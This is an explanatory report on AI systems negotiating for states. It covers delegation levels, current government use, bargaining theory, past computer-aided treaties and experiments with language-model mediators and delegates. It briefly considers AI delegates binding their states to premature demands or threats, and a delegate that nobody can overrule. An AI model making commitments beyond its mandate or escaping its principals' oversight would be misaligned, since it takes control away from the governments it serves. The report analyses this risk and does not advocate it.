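# AI negotiators acting for states: joint gains and premature commitments

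## States, their negotiators and what an AI delegate would do

States negotiate over borders, tariffs, fishing quotas, ceasefires and limits on weapons. A government usually sends diplomats with instructions, the diplomats trade offers with the other side's, and the government accepts or rejects what they bring home. In recent years governments have given some of this work to AI systems, so far mostly reading and drafting. They could go further and let an AI system bargain and agree to terms for the state. Such a system is an AI delegate, which negotiates for a party, the principal, and has authority to accept terms or make commitments on the principal's behalf.

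AI delegates might find deals that diplomats miss, but they might also lock states into clashing demands. A machine can compare thousands of combinations of terms while a delegation is still discussing one, and some of those combinations may leave every side better off. But speed also helps a party that wants to announce its final demand before its rival does. If both sides announce final demands that no single deal can meet, they end up with no deal.

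Gerald McMahon raised a related worry in *AI Agents in Diplomacy*, published in May 2024 by Harvard's Belfer Center, a research institute for international affairs. McMahon considered AI avatars of foreign leaders, which officials could use to rehearse negotiations. Such avatars might calm relations by making governments easier to predict, or they might push leaders into deception and surprise as the only way to stay unpredictable. An AI delegate would differ from these avatars by acting as well as predicting.

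### Assistant, mediator, delegate

An AI assistant helps one side's diplomats by summarising drafts, checking proposals against earlier statements, suggesting wording or playing the opponent in a rehearsal. A person decides what to do with its output. An AI mediator proposes terms to all the parties without bargaining for any of them, and each party can refuse. An AI delegate bargains for one party and can bind it. These roles differ more in authority than in skill, since the same language model could fill all three.

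*Automatic Diplomatic* (rohanselvaradov, 2023) sorts the possible uses of AI in diplomacy into five levels, modelled on the scale for self-driving cars. At Level 1, a system helps on request. At Level 2, it handles pieces of diplomacy, such as negotiating a prisoner exchange. At Level 3, it picks from options that people have drawn up, under their oversight. At Level 4, it chooses and carries out any policy short of war, and at Level 5 it can also declare war. Even a Level 2 system could be an AI delegate, if the state lets it agree to a prisoner exchange without asking first.

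The line between an AI adviser and an AI delegate is blurry in practice. In a 2025 NPR story, Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*, Andrew Moore of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expects that AIs may eventually open talks themselves, after which the humans "hash out the final pieces". A person would still sign the agreement, but the AI would have made the opening offers, and a public offer can be hard to take back. Habit can also blur the line. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) summarises a February 2026 panel at which Robyn Scott, who heads Apolitical, a company that trains public servants, warned of people "sleeping at the wheel": they stop checking a system once it is usually right. A minister who signs whatever the system recommends has something close to a delegate, even if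 the system is officially an adviser.

### What states use in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no state is known to have let an AI system make binding commitments on its behalf. Most of the uses that governments, diplomats and think tanks describe publicly are forms of assistance, and a few are closer to mediation. Governments do not publish everything, and an AI may already be steering some human negotiator in private. Formal authority to bind a state would be harder to hide, because the other side wants to know who can commit the state before it relies on the commitment.

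In the most recent public example, Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's special envoy for investment and economic cooperation, told reporters on 27 November 2026 how AI helps prepare for international talks. He said one can load data into a model, ask what an agreement would look like, and then ask how to make the text reflect the Russian position more fully and with better arguments. He added that people must always check the result. ПРАЙМ's *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026), from the Russian business news agency Prime, quotes him on agreements in general. УНН's *Представитель путина заявил, что обсуждает детали мирного соглашения с Украиной* (2026), from a Ukrainian agency, reports his remarks as being about the settlement of the war in Ukraine and notes that he did not name the model. In both accounts, he describes an assistant used to tilt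 a draft towards one side, which is a different task from finding terms that suit both.

The US State and Defense departments were running their own experiments by 2025, according to Michigan Public, and Britain was working on AI for planning negotiation scenarios. The Belfer Center's December 2025 report, *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, says that AI already drafts speeches, analyses video of UN Security Council debates, sorts consular email and detects early signs of conflict, and that it can simulate negotiations. The report forecasts that in the short term AI will remain only a tool that diplomats use.

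The best-documented tool for designing a treaty is an online simulator of a Russia-Ukraine peace agreement, offered by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, as part of its *Strategic Headwinds*. A user builds a draft from 20 possible provisions on territory, security, economic conditions and justice. For each of four parties (Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe), the simulator scores every provision from 0 to 10 on how well it satisfies the party and from 0 to 10 on how willing the party is to bargain over it. A chart shows each party's satisfaction with the whole draft against a minimum threshold, below which the party would probably walk out. If a party falls below the threshold, the user can press a button to highlight provisions that might repair the draft.

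AI's share in this is smaller than it may sound. The NPR story describes a model trained on hundreds of peace treaties. In CSIS's own account of the method, AI helped to analyse published peace proposals and so to identify the 20 provisions, while the scores came from a survey of policy specialists and people close to the talks. The simulator therefore searches for deals that outside experts think the governments would accept. The governments' real priorities, which they have every reason to hide, are not in it. CSIS analysts put the same survey data to use in November 2025, when they compared the Trump administration's peace plan with the provisions that experts had considered plausible, in CSIS's *Will Trump’s Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?*

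For *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, an earlier CSIS study published in February 2025, Ian Reynolds and Benjamin Jensen gave commercial language models the full text of 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 news articles about possible talks. Software retrieved the relevant passages for each question, so that the models answered from those texts and invented less. The researchers asked what past agreements had in common, and next what might obstruct a deal over Ukraine. They then asked for three draft settlements. The minimal draft had a ceasefire and a Russian withdrawal, with no security guarantees. The moderate one added a buffer zone, monitors, a non-aggression pact and Ukrainian neutrality. The most ambitious included a mutual defence pact between Ukraine and Russia.

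That last idea is certainly one that diplomats had missed! Reynolds and Jensen remark that it may not appeal to Washington, to Europe or to Ukrainian politicians. The model had read a great many treaties, but nobody had given it a measure of what each side wanted, and without one a new proposal is only new. (The models of early 2025 were also much weaker than today's.)

The clearest case from the climate talks is a session in Bonn in July 2025, where negotiators from nine African countries used AI to order their priorities and look for common ground. The system generated structured questions, pointed out neglected perspectives and combined the participants' contributions as they worked. It came close to being a mediator because it served nine governments at once, although they were preparing together rather than bargaining against one another. Participants reported a 60% cut in coordination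 time, and 91% said they gained insights they would otherwise have missed. These figures come from *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations*, which the founders of ComplexChaos, the start-up that co-led the project, wrote for the World Economic Forum, so they are best read as a vendor's account of its own product.

At the United Nations, diplomats ordinarily just paste a draft resolution into a chatbot and ask for a summary, Pérez-Hernández writes in *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents*. He advised the diplomats steering the General Assembly resolution that set up a scientific panel on AI. He thinks that AI agents, which work unprompted, could let a delegation of three do work that used to take fifteen people, though this is his own estimate from a few months of trials. He also thinks agents could simulate how other delegations would react to new wording. Gabriela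 Ramos, formerly of UNESCO, told the February 2026 panel that the agency's recommendation on AI ethics involved 193 countries and 55,000 comments, and that AI could have helped to map the different positions.

Most people who build or study these tools want humans to keep making the decisions. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, which Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds wrote after a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technologists, recommends AI that supports a human mediator and leaves the mediator in control. Michael McQuade, who runs the Belfer Center's programme on emerging technology, spoke at the February panel of using AI to augment people in "a fundamentally human process". However, the stated aim of the programme's *Computational Statecraft* project is to integrate "intelligent non-human agents" into high-stakes decisions. It is hard to quantify how much working diplomats already use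 AI. The AI Negotiation Forum, a gathering of practitioners and researchers, scheduled a global survey for October and November 2026 and meets on 10 January 2027.

When rohanselvaradov drew up the five levels in April 2023, only Level 1 was publicly known to be in use. The systems have improved greatly since then, but states are still not known to give them more authority than Level 1 allows.

### Payoffs, breakdown and the Pareto frontier

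A payoff is a number for how much a party values an outcome, taking into account everything the party cares about, such as money, security, prestige and the next election. Payoffs show which of two deals is better for one party, but they cannot be compared between parties, so two states that each get 70 are not necessarily equally happy.

The breakdown outcome is what each party gets if the talks produce no agreement. Negotiation handbooks call a party's best course in that case its BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. A party has no reason to sign anything worth less to it than breakdown, and the walk-out threshold in the CSIS simulator is based on this principle.

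Suppose two states, A and B, are negotiating over two issues, X and Y. X might be the fishing quota in a disputed sea and Y the water of a shared river. State A values X at 70 and Y at 30, while State B values X at 30 and Y at 70. Each state values part of an issue proportionally, so half of X is worth 35 to A and 15 to B. If the talks break down, each state gets 0.

| Outcome | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
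|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | 0 | 0 |
| Y to A, X to B | 30 | 30 |
| Both issues halved | 50 | 50 |
| X to A, Y to B | 70 | 70 |
| Both issues to A | 100 | 0 |

Halving both issues gives each state 50, when each could have 70. Tired negotiators might well accept the even split because it looks fair. Moving from (50, 50) to (70, 70) is a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. Whenever A holds some of Y and B holds some of X, they can gain by exchanging equal shares, because each gives up part of the issue it values at 30 for an equal part of the issue it values at 70. Human negotiators often fail to make such swaps, partly because each side conceals which issue it cares about more.

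The Pareto frontier is the set of deals from which no Pareto improvement is possible. If A receives a share x of X and a share y of Y, the payoffs are

A: 70x + 30y  
B: 30(1 − x) + 70(1 − y)

and the frontier consists of the deals that leave nothing to swap. Either B has all of Y and the two states share X, which traces a straight line from (0, 100) to (70, 70), or A has all of X and they share Y, which continues the line down to (100, 0). That last deal gives B nothing and is still on the frontier, because any change that helped B would hurt A. The frontier is no guide to fairness.

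It also doesn't settle who gets what. Every point on the frontier between roughly (50, 79) and (79, 50) leaves neither state worse off than the halved deal at (50, 50), but A prefers one end of that stretch and B prefers the other. Two delegates could therefore agree that halving is wasteful and still disagree about what should replace it.

### Commitments, promises, threats and warnings

A good deal of that fight consists of attempts to tie one's own hands. A commitment is an act by which a party removes, or makes costly, its own later options, so that others expect it to follow through. Suppose A's parliament passes a law forbidding any deal worth less than 80 to A, which means all of X and a third of Y. If B believes that the law will hold, B can take the remaining two thirds of Y, worth about 47, or take breakdown and get 0. It takes the 47. By giving up its freedom to accept less, A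 has moved the deal from (70, 70) to (80, 47). (Handing the talks to a delegate that nobody can overrule may be another way to achieve this.)

A promise is a commitment to do something the other party wants if it does its part. Promises matter whenever one side of a bargain must deliver before the other. Suppose A controls the river and B the fishing grounds, and B is to give up the fish this year in return for the water next year. Once A has the fish, it would do better to keep the water too, for a payoff of 100 instead of 70. B can foresee this and may refuse the deal. If A can bind itself to deliver, each state gets 70, so the power to commit can create joint gains as well as win one state a larger share of them.

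A threat is a commitment to harm the other party unless it concedes, even though carrying out the threat would also harm the party making it. A might declare that unless B gives way, it will impose sanctions that lower B's payoff by 40 and its own by 10. If B refuses and A follows through, the states end at (−10, −40) instead of (0, 0). Since A would rather not impose the sanctions when the moment comes, the threat works only if A has somehow bound itself to carry it out. A warning needs no such binding, because the speaker is describing what it would do anyway, in its own interest, if the talks failed, such as buying its fish elsewhere. A true warning gives B better information without changing the outcome of a breakdown, whereas a threat makes that outcome worse for both states. Diplomats often phrase threats as warnings, so an observer can't tell from the wording alone which one a delegate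 has made.

### Two hypotheses

The joint-gains hypothesis concerns the deals that get made. It holds that when AI delegates reach agreement for states, they leave fewer Pareto improvements unused than human diplomats would have left on the same issues and under the same mandates. (A mandate is the set of limits within which a state authorises its negotiator to act.)

The premature-commitment hypothesis is that AI delegates would, more often than human diplomats in the same position, bind their principals to demands or threats before they know enough about the other side's position or commitments to see that this is safe. More negotiations would then end in breakdown, or in threats carried out, because the two sides had made incompatible commitments, meaning binding demands that no available deal can satisfy together. In the example, if A and B have each committed to accept nothing below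 80, no available deal satisfies both, and each gets 0 even though (70, 70) was available.

Both hypotheses can be true, since one is about the size of the gains and the other is about how the parties fight over them. Which effect matters more depends on how often each occurs and how bad failure is. Suppose that human diplomats always split both issues evenly, which is worth 50 to each state, while AI delegates get 70 for each state when they agree but fail to agree with probability p. If failure is worth 0, each state can expect 70(1 − p) from AI delegates, which is more than 50 as long as p is below about 29%. If failure also leads to threats that leave each state at −40, the limit drops to about 18%. If failure means a war that each state would rate at −430, AI delegates are the better choice only if they fail less than 4% of the time.

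## Why human negotiators miss gains both sides would accept

The break-even calculations above assumed that human diplomats split both issues evenly and that each side therefore misses 20 points it could have gained. Whether AI delegates would gain those points depends on why people miss them. Some of the reasons involve stamina and attention, which machines have plenty of. Others would apply to any negotiator, however able.

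### Priorities are worth hiding

Suppose A values X at 70 points and Y at 30, and B values them the other way round. Each reports these values by dividing 100 points between X and Y. Among the deals where neither side can gain without the other losing, they take the one that gives both the same score. If both report honestly, A gets X, B gets Y, and each scores 70.

Now suppose A claims to value the two issues equally, at 50 each. Giving up Y then looks like a big sacrifice, so under the rule A gets a sixth of Y in return, as well as all of X. Each side scores about 58 on the stated values. On A's real values the deal is worth 75, so A has gained 5 points by overstating its interest in Y, while B has dropped from 70 to about 58.

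B can exaggerate the value of X in the same way. If both states claim to be indifferent between the issues, they seem to have nothing to trade, and an even split, worth 50 to each, looks as good as any other deal. If both exaggerate further, and each claims to value at 60 the issue it really values at 30, the rule gives Y to A and X to B, which is worth 30 to each.

Both sides share the gains from disclosure, but only the side that discloses runs the risk of exploitation, as Yang and Nyarko (2026) put it in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*. They add that bringing in a mediator does not by itself give rational parties a reason to open up. (Disclosure gets safer once the parties have signed a first deal, which is the idea behind post-settlement settlement, where a neutral party then proposes a better one.)

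Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that when a buyer and a seller each bargain in their own best interest, no procedure produces a sale every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does. Their result is for one seller with one indivisible object and one buyer with money. Each side knows what the object is worth to itself, but knows only the range and probabilities of the other side's possible values. The two values are independent, every value within each range is possible, and the ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a sale would produce any gain. Both sides care only about their average winnings, either can refuse to take part if it expects to lose, and no outsider puts in money.

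Suppose state A is selling state B a disused naval base, and the base's value to each state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $100 million. Both write down a price at the same moment. If B's price is higher, the sale goes through at the average of the two. Otherwise A keeps the base. The economists Chatterjee and Samuelson worked out an equilibrium of this game, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its own. A asks for two thirds of what the base is worth to it plus $25 million, and B offers two thirds of what the base is worth to it plus about $8.3 million. If the base is worth $50 million to A and $60 million to B, A asks for $58.3 million and B offers $48.3 million, so there is no sale, even though any price between $50 million and $60 million would have suited both.

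In that equilibrium, A sells the base only if B values it at least $25 million more than A does. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other rules yield a larger average gain. The sale happens in only 56% of the cases where B values the base more than A does. The missed sales would have produced little gain, so the two states still get 84% of the total possible gain.

A cleverer procedure would not solve the problem. A go-between could replace any procedure by hearing both sides' true values in confidence and then doing what they would have done for themselves, so it is enough to examine procedures in which each side does best by reporting its true value. In the naval-base case, giving both sides that incentive means each must receive, on average, the whole gain from the sale. The sale produces that gain only once, so an outsider would have to make up the difference, which averages about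 $16.7 million, the same as the average gain from the sale.

The theorem holds however skilled the negotiators are. A more capable delegate that keeps its principal's secrets only plays the equilibrium more exactly, and two naively honest diplomats would capture more of the joint gains than two perfectly strategic machines. A delegate could avoid this loss only by changing the theorem's conditions, for instance by proving to the other side what its principal really wants.

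Many treaties don't meet the conditions. If everyone knows that the buyer values the object more, any fixed price between the seller's highest possible value and the buyer's lowest will work. Figueroa and Skreta (2026) found in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* that full efficiency is sometimes possible with two assets. It is possible when each side owns one asset and the two are worth more together, or when one side owns both and they are worth less together than separately. In the opposite cases, it is impossible. They also cite earlier work showing that the efficiency loss shrinks when parties link a large number of independent decisions, roughly because nobody can plausibly claim that everything is a top priority. A treaty with dozens of issues may therefore lose less to secrecy than the sale of one naval base.

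### The fixed pie and the number of packages

Negotiators also miss gains because they misjudge each other's interests. *Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) found that most negotiators start out expecting the other side's interests to be the opposite of their own, which psychologists call the fixed-pie bias. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) pooled 32 experiments in which two parties had compatible interests but could fail to act on them. According to Yang and Nyarko's summary, when both sides wanted the same outcome on an issue, they missed it in one in five agreements, even though neither had to give anything up to get it. Some people settled for the worse outcome even after realising that they agreed.

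*Negotiating Agreement in Politics* (Mansbridge and Martin, 2013), a report for a task force of the American Political Science Association, says the bias can keep up to 60% of participants from seeing possible gains. Much of the evidence comes from laboratories, where participants have not spent careers on the issues they negotiate. Professional diplomats with months to prepare may well do better.

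Negotiators seem to miss joint gains partly because they have taken a side. *They saw a negotiation* reports experiments in which neutral observers spotted compatible interests more often than the negotiators did. Greater involvement made partisan observers less accurate and neutral observers more accurate. If the same holds for machines, an AI mediator would have an advantage over an equally capable AI delegate.

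Extra capacity also helps negotiators find joint gains, at least among people. *Team negotiation* (Thompson, Peterson and Brodt, 1996) found that joint profit rose when at least one side was a team, because teams exchanged more information and found more trade-offs. Many delegations are too small to have this extra capacity. *Diplomacy in the AI Era* (Foloppe, 2025), a Geneva master's thesis, describes missions of five or fewer diplomats that cannot process everything other delegations send them.

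The number of possible treaties is also enormous. The Law of the Sea conference, which negotiated the rules for the world's oceans from 1973 to 1982, had 25 items on its agenda. With just three options for each item, there are 3²⁵, or about 847 billion, possible packages. A delegate who spent one second on each would need nearly 27,000 years. Even the 20 provisions in the CSIS simulator, each either in or out, allow more than a million different drafts.

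If the value of a package is the sum of its parts, as with X and Y, negotiators don't have to check every package. They can rank the issues by how much more A cares about them than B does and give A the ones at the top. The search becomes hard when issues interact, as when a buffer zone is worth little without monitors. Computers are good at this kind of search, so a faster negotiator would do more to remove this cause of missed gains than any other. But the search requires information about what each side wants, and the parties still have reasons to hide it.

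### Deals that have to pass at home

A government can also want a better deal but be unable to deliver it. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam called international bargaining a two-level game, because negotiators bargain with each other while each also needs approval at home from a parliament, a ruling party, an army or the voters. He called the set of deals that would get this approval a win-set. A treaty is possible only where the win-sets of all the parties overlap.

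Suppose that fishing ports hold the deciding seats in B's parliament, which will reject any treaty that gives away more than half of X. Farmers along the river hold the deciding seats in A's parliament, which will not give up more than half of Y. These limits rule out the swap to (70, 70). No deal that both parliaments would pass improves on the even split of (50, 50) for one state without hurting the other. An observer who knew only the payoffs would wrongly blame the even split on the negotiators' lack of imagination.

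A more capable negotiator can ease this constraint a little. It might think of compensating the farmers out of fishing revenue, which could persuade A's parliament to give up the river. But the parliament must still approve the deal. In the United States, as Mansbridge and Martin point out, members of Congress must find at least partial agreement within their parties, across party lines, between the two houses and with the president. Putnam also noticed that a small win-set is useful in bargaining, because "my parliament would never accept that" is a good reason for the other side to concede. Governments therefore have an incentive to exaggerate opposition at home and hide what their parliaments would accept.

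### A computer model at the Law of the Sea talks

By 1977 the Law of the Sea conference had settled many of its main issues in principle but was stuck on seabed mining. Parts of the Pacific floor are covered in small lumps rich in nickel, copper and cobalt, and the delegates had to decide how much mining companies would pay to a new international authority. Developing countries expected huge profits and wanted high payments, while industrialised countries expected thin profits and wanted low payments. Many observers saw this as a zero-sum game.

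Lance Antrim, who helped build the computer model that the delegates came to use, describes its history in *Coastal Zone and Continental Shelf Conflict Resolution*, edited by Nyhart (1985). The model, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), simulated a hypothetical mining operation and calculated the company's rate of return from the costs, metal prices and payment scheme that a user entered. At a workshop away from the UN grounds, Norway's ambassador, Jens Evensen, asked for an analysis of his proposal and then said he would use the results to revise it. European mining representatives attacked the model at the same workshop, which helped convince developing countries that the American model was not biased against them.

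The simulations helped the negotiators exploit a difference in priorities. Developing countries cared about the total a mine would pay over its lifetime, whenever the money came, while industrialised countries cared about the company's income in the early years. Both sides could therefore gain from a scheme that charged companies little at first and more later. In 1979 the US delegation used the model to show that the draft terms weighed more heavily on barely profitable mines than on very profitable ones. Tommy Koh of Singapore, who chaired the negotiating group, had scores of alternatives tested on an Apple II computer.

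The final text set a royalty of 2% until a company had recovered its investment and 4% afterwards, and a share of profits that rose from 35% to as much as 70%. In the tests, a mine that returned 9.8% before these payments returned 8.6% after them and paid the authority $429 million in total, while one that returned 26.6% before payments returned 23.9% after them and paid $1,964 million.

This is good evidence that the model changed the terms, since Antrim can match particular analyses to particular revisions. It is weaker evidence that the delegates would have failed without it. Antrim was describing his own team's work, and he grants that chance played a part in bringing this model, out of several, to the conference. Koh was also changing the procedure. *The Negotiating Process of UNCLOS III*, his lecture outline, describes how he shrank the talks from about 140 delegations to some 30 experts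 and finally to four negotiators, from Argentina, Mauritius, Pakistan and the United States. Those smaller talks might have produced a compromise with only simple calculations.

Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the committee on the seabed, complained in 1978 that calculations based on fictitious data had reduced delegates to "mere spectators". Sebenius (1982), who had taken part in the talks, warned in *The computer as mediator* that models may prove irrelevant where basic values or ideologies clash. The United States raised no objection to the financial terms when it reviewed the whole convention, but it still rejected the treaty. The convention passed in 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. A further agreement in 1994, whose origins Kikugawa (2009) traces, set aside the detailed payment schedule, so no mine has ever paid under it.

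### Sulphur cuts by calculation

Sulphur dioxide from one country's power stations falls as acid rain on another's forests, and the damage depends on where the gas comes from as well as how much is emitted. In 1985 European governments agreed a protocol that required every signatory to cut emissions by 30%. This resembles splitting each issue evenly, since it ignores that a tonne is cheaper to remove in some places and does more harm in others.

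For the next protocol, signed in Oslo in 1994, negotiators used RAINS, a model built at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA). It combined emissions, wind patterns and abatement costs with maps of critical loads. AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* defines a critical load as the highest yearly deposition that is unlikely to harm an ecosystem in the long term. IIASA's *From RAINS to GAINS and international legislation* says the negotiators used the model extensively in "optimization mode", which searches for the cheapest set of cuts that meets a given environmental target.

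The text changed accordingly, from a flat rate to separate ceilings for each country. Germany promised to cut its emissions by 87% and Greece by only 4%, according to Patt's *Transboundary air pollution*. Diplomats probably would not have arrived at such uneven numbers without some calculation of this sort. Førsund's *Modelling Transboundary Air Pollution* (1999) called RAINS the best example so far of an environmental economics model in real use.

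In *The Oslo protocol on sulfur reduction*, Finus and Tjotta (2003) compared the cuts each country promised with an estimate of what it would have done in its own interest without a treaty, and concluded that the protocol was not a major advance. RAINS probably had a large influence on how governments divided up the cuts, and perhaps a small one on how far they cut beyond what they would have done anyway. The cheapest plan for Europe as a whole is also not necessarily a Pareto improvement, since a country with a lot of cheap abatement may have to pay for cleaner air in neighbouring countries.

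### One text at Camp David

At Camp David in September 1978, President Carter's team used a drafting procedure to mediate between Egypt and Israel, which had held Egypt's Sinai peninsula since 1967. The Americans wrote a draft that was neither side's proposal, asked each side to criticize it, revised it and asked again. The two sides only had to criticize the American text, not make concessions to each other. Roger Fisher and William Ury recommend this method in *Getting to Yes* (1981) and count some 23 drafts in 13 days.

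They explain the result as a trade between different interests. Egypt wanted sovereignty over the Sinai and Israel wanted no Egyptian tanks near its border, so Egypt got the land back and agreed to keep large parts of it demilitarised. The idea of this trade predated the single text. In December 1977, Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, had offered to restore Egyptian sovereignty over a largely demilitarised Sinai, as long as Israel kept its settlements and airfields there. On the Sinai, the summit added Israel's agreement to give those up as well.

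The drafting procedure may have made that easier, but other things did too. Carter put heavy personal pressure on both leaders and mostly kept them apart. The United States later helped pay for two new air bases in the Negev desert, which is the kind of outside money that Myerson and Satterthwaite's conditions exclude. No one can rerun the summit without the single text, so the only evidence for its effect is the testimony of participants and admirers. A machine could have written 23 drafts in a few minutes, but it could not have resolved the question of the settlements, which Begin would agree only to put before Israel's parliament. The parliament approved their removal two weeks later, by 84 votes to 19.

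## Experiments on whether AI finds better deals

Researchers have tested language models both as mediators between people and as delegates that bargain against each other. Results so far are more encouraging for mediators, but their task is easier because they don't have to win. Most of the experiments involve sales, games and simulated trade. Testing the joint-gains hypothesis requires comparing machines with people on the same problem, and only a few experiments do this.

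### Why it is safer to talk after signing

In 1985 Howard Raiffa, a Harvard decision theorist, proposed a procedure called post-settlement settlement. Two parties negotiate in the usual way and sign a deal. A neutral outsider then talks to each of them in private, asks what they really care about and suggests a replacement. The first deal stands unless both accept the replacement.

The first deal protects both sides if the mediator later suggests a worse one. Suppose A and B, from the earlier example, have signed the even split, worth 50 to each. If both tell the mediator their true priorities, it suggests giving X to A and Y to B, and each moves up to 70. If both exaggerate as before, it suggests the wrong swap, worth only 30 to each. They refuse and keep their 50, whereas without a first deal they would do better to take the 30 than to get nothing.

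The net doesn't stop all lying, though. If only A exaggerates, the mediator may suggest the lopsided deal from the earlier example, worth 75 to A and about 58 to B, and B will accept it because 58 is better than 50. An honest party can't end up worse off than under the deal it signed, but it may get less of the improvement.

Yang and Nyarko argue that a secret also loses much of its bargaining value once the parties have settled the price. A buyer who needs a web domain before a product launch hides the deadline while negotiating the price, because the seller could hold out for more. Afterwards she can mention it, and the seller may want a quick sale too. As evidence they cite a procurement auction that Onderstal and Yang studied in 2020, in which suppliers knew which project location the buyer liked best. Only 42% of bidders recommended that location before the auction, but 94% of winners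 did so afterwards.

A sceptic could object that this is just a second negotiation with a better fallback. Yang and Nyarko cite experiments in which a better fallback made people no more open, or even less open. A seller who hears about the deadline could still ask for more money in return for speed. Confidentiality matters because it lets the mediator propose a quick transfer without telling the seller how badly the buyer needs it.

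### A web domain and a three-minute interview

In January 2026 Yang and Nyarko recruited 344 adults in the United States and paired them to negotiate the sale of a web domain. The seller played a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the buyer played a small business owner. They chatted by text and could make binding offers, each with a price and a box for other terms. Each participant earned $3 for taking part and up to $3 more, depending on how good the final agreement was for them. Both members of a pair could earn the full bonus.

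In the control group, the first deal was final. In the other group, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed each side separately for three minutes. The interviewer had the deal and the chat transcript but not each participant's confidential instructions, though participants could paste in parts of them. A second AI agent then combined the two interviews into a new proposal, which replaced the old deal only if both sides accepted.

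Both sides accepted in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). In nine pairs only one side accepted, and in one pair neither did. Participants who used the mediator rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 on a 7-point scale, compared with 4.90 in the control group, a difference of 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.11). They also rated the agreement 0.71 points fairer and were slightly more inclined to think the other side was happy.

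The mediator kept the price the same in 73 of its 75 proposals. It added terms on when and how the buyer would pay (in 70 proposals) and on who would handle the transfer and cover its fees (in 65). Only 12 of these 75 pairs had written anything besides a price into their own deal. Across both groups, most of the extra terms people had written restated the price or who would own the domain, so most pairs had evidently negotiated only the price.

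### Does a yes prove an improvement?

Yang and Nyarko treat the acceptances as evidence that the mediator routinely found Pareto improvements. If both people understood the new deal and preferred it, it was a Pareto improvement, at least for the two of them. But the experiment had no table of points for checking what the new terms were worth to them. It measured only what they said immediately afterwards.

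There are also reasons to say yes to a deal that is no better. The instructions had told participants that the AI would try to find "win-win improvements", and a clause about payment dates is easy to wave through when the bonus is $3. The control group had no comparable conversation, so some of the extra satisfaction may come from the attention, as Yang and Nyarko acknowledge. People who had used the mediator did not find their agreements any clearer or easier to carry out, although practical details were most of what it had added. (Both groups gave clarity about 6.2 out of 7, which left little room to improve.)

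The interviews also turned up suggestions that people didn't want. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of 152 interviews, more than anything else, but only 29 of the 105 people who expressed a view on it clearly wanted it. An interview can weed out such ideas before they reach a proposal. Most of the accepted deals were probably small but real improvements. Acceptances don't measure how small the improvements were or how far the deals still fell short of the Pareto frontier.

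Earlier software had much less success. Negotiators put numbers on their preferences before the talks, and the software then searched for packages that scored better for both. Yang and Nyarko describe a 1997 test by Rangaswamy and Shell in which 14 pairs with an inefficient deal reached the post-settlement stage. Six of them reopened the deal and three improved it. On Inspire, a web-based system widely used in research, 163 pairs reached inefficient deals in a scenario about bicycle parts. Only 52 of them entered the post-settlement stage, and 21, or about 13% of the 163, improved their deal.

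Part of the trouble was that people's priorities shifted while they negotiated and Inspire didn't let them update their numbers, so packages computed from the old ones no longer appealed to them. They also had to go back to the other side and start haggling again, which they found unpleasant. The GPT-4.1 mediator asked about priorities after the deal and drafted the new text itself, which people only had to accept or reject.

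Those are plausible reasons for a higher success rate, but the 87% and the 13% measure different things. The Inspire figure is the share of pairs with an inefficient first deal who then improved it on a numerical score. Yang and Nyarko counted acceptances among all pairs with a deal. Running both systems on the same problem with scored payoffs would show how much of the gap is real.

### Delegates reach agreement, but not the frontier

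An AI delegate has to look for joint gains while protecting its principal's secrets and trying to get a good share. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) used AgenticPay, a set of 160 simulated negotiations over online shopping, food deliveries, taxi rides and flat rentals, to test how well language models do this. Buyers and sellers bargain over the price and other terms, such as the length of a lease or the right to return goods. Each agent knows only what the terms are worth to its own side.

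A dollar off the price moves a dollar from seller to buyer, so joint gains have to come from the other terms. If a tenant would pay $100 for a longer lease and granting it costs the landlord $30, including it adds $70 to their joint gain, whatever the rent. Liu and colleagues could calculate the largest possible joint gain by choosing the option with the highest combined value for each term, and compare it with what the agents achieved.

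The agents nearly always reached an agreement. Depending on the model, between 0.6% and 8.2% of negotiations ran out of time, and talks lasted three to seven rounds on average, out of a possible 20. But the agreements captured only 57% to 67% of the possible joint gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the frontier most often, getting within about 5% of the maximum in 21.2% of cases, but many of those deals were lopsided. No model reached deals that were both near the frontier and reasonably fair more than 8.9% of the time.

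This looks bad for the joint-gains hypothesis, but the models' bargaining doesn't explain all of the loss. They had instructions to keep their preferences confidential, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that secrecy can waste gains even when both sides play perfectly. In markets with several buyers or sellers, Liu and colleagues also measured each deal against the best possible pairing, so an agent could lose points by trading with the wrong partner. The experiments also had no human players for comparison, so the shortfall shows only how far the models were from perfect, and perhaps people would have done worse.

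*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports a much better score for similar technology in a supply-chain experiment. A seller makes goods for $30 each, and a buyer resells them at $60. The two must agree on a quantity, which affects their joint gain, and a total payment, which only divides it. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller thinks the two equally likely. The joint gain is largest when the buyer orders the average demand, because one more unit would then cost $30 to make and have an even chance of selling for $60.

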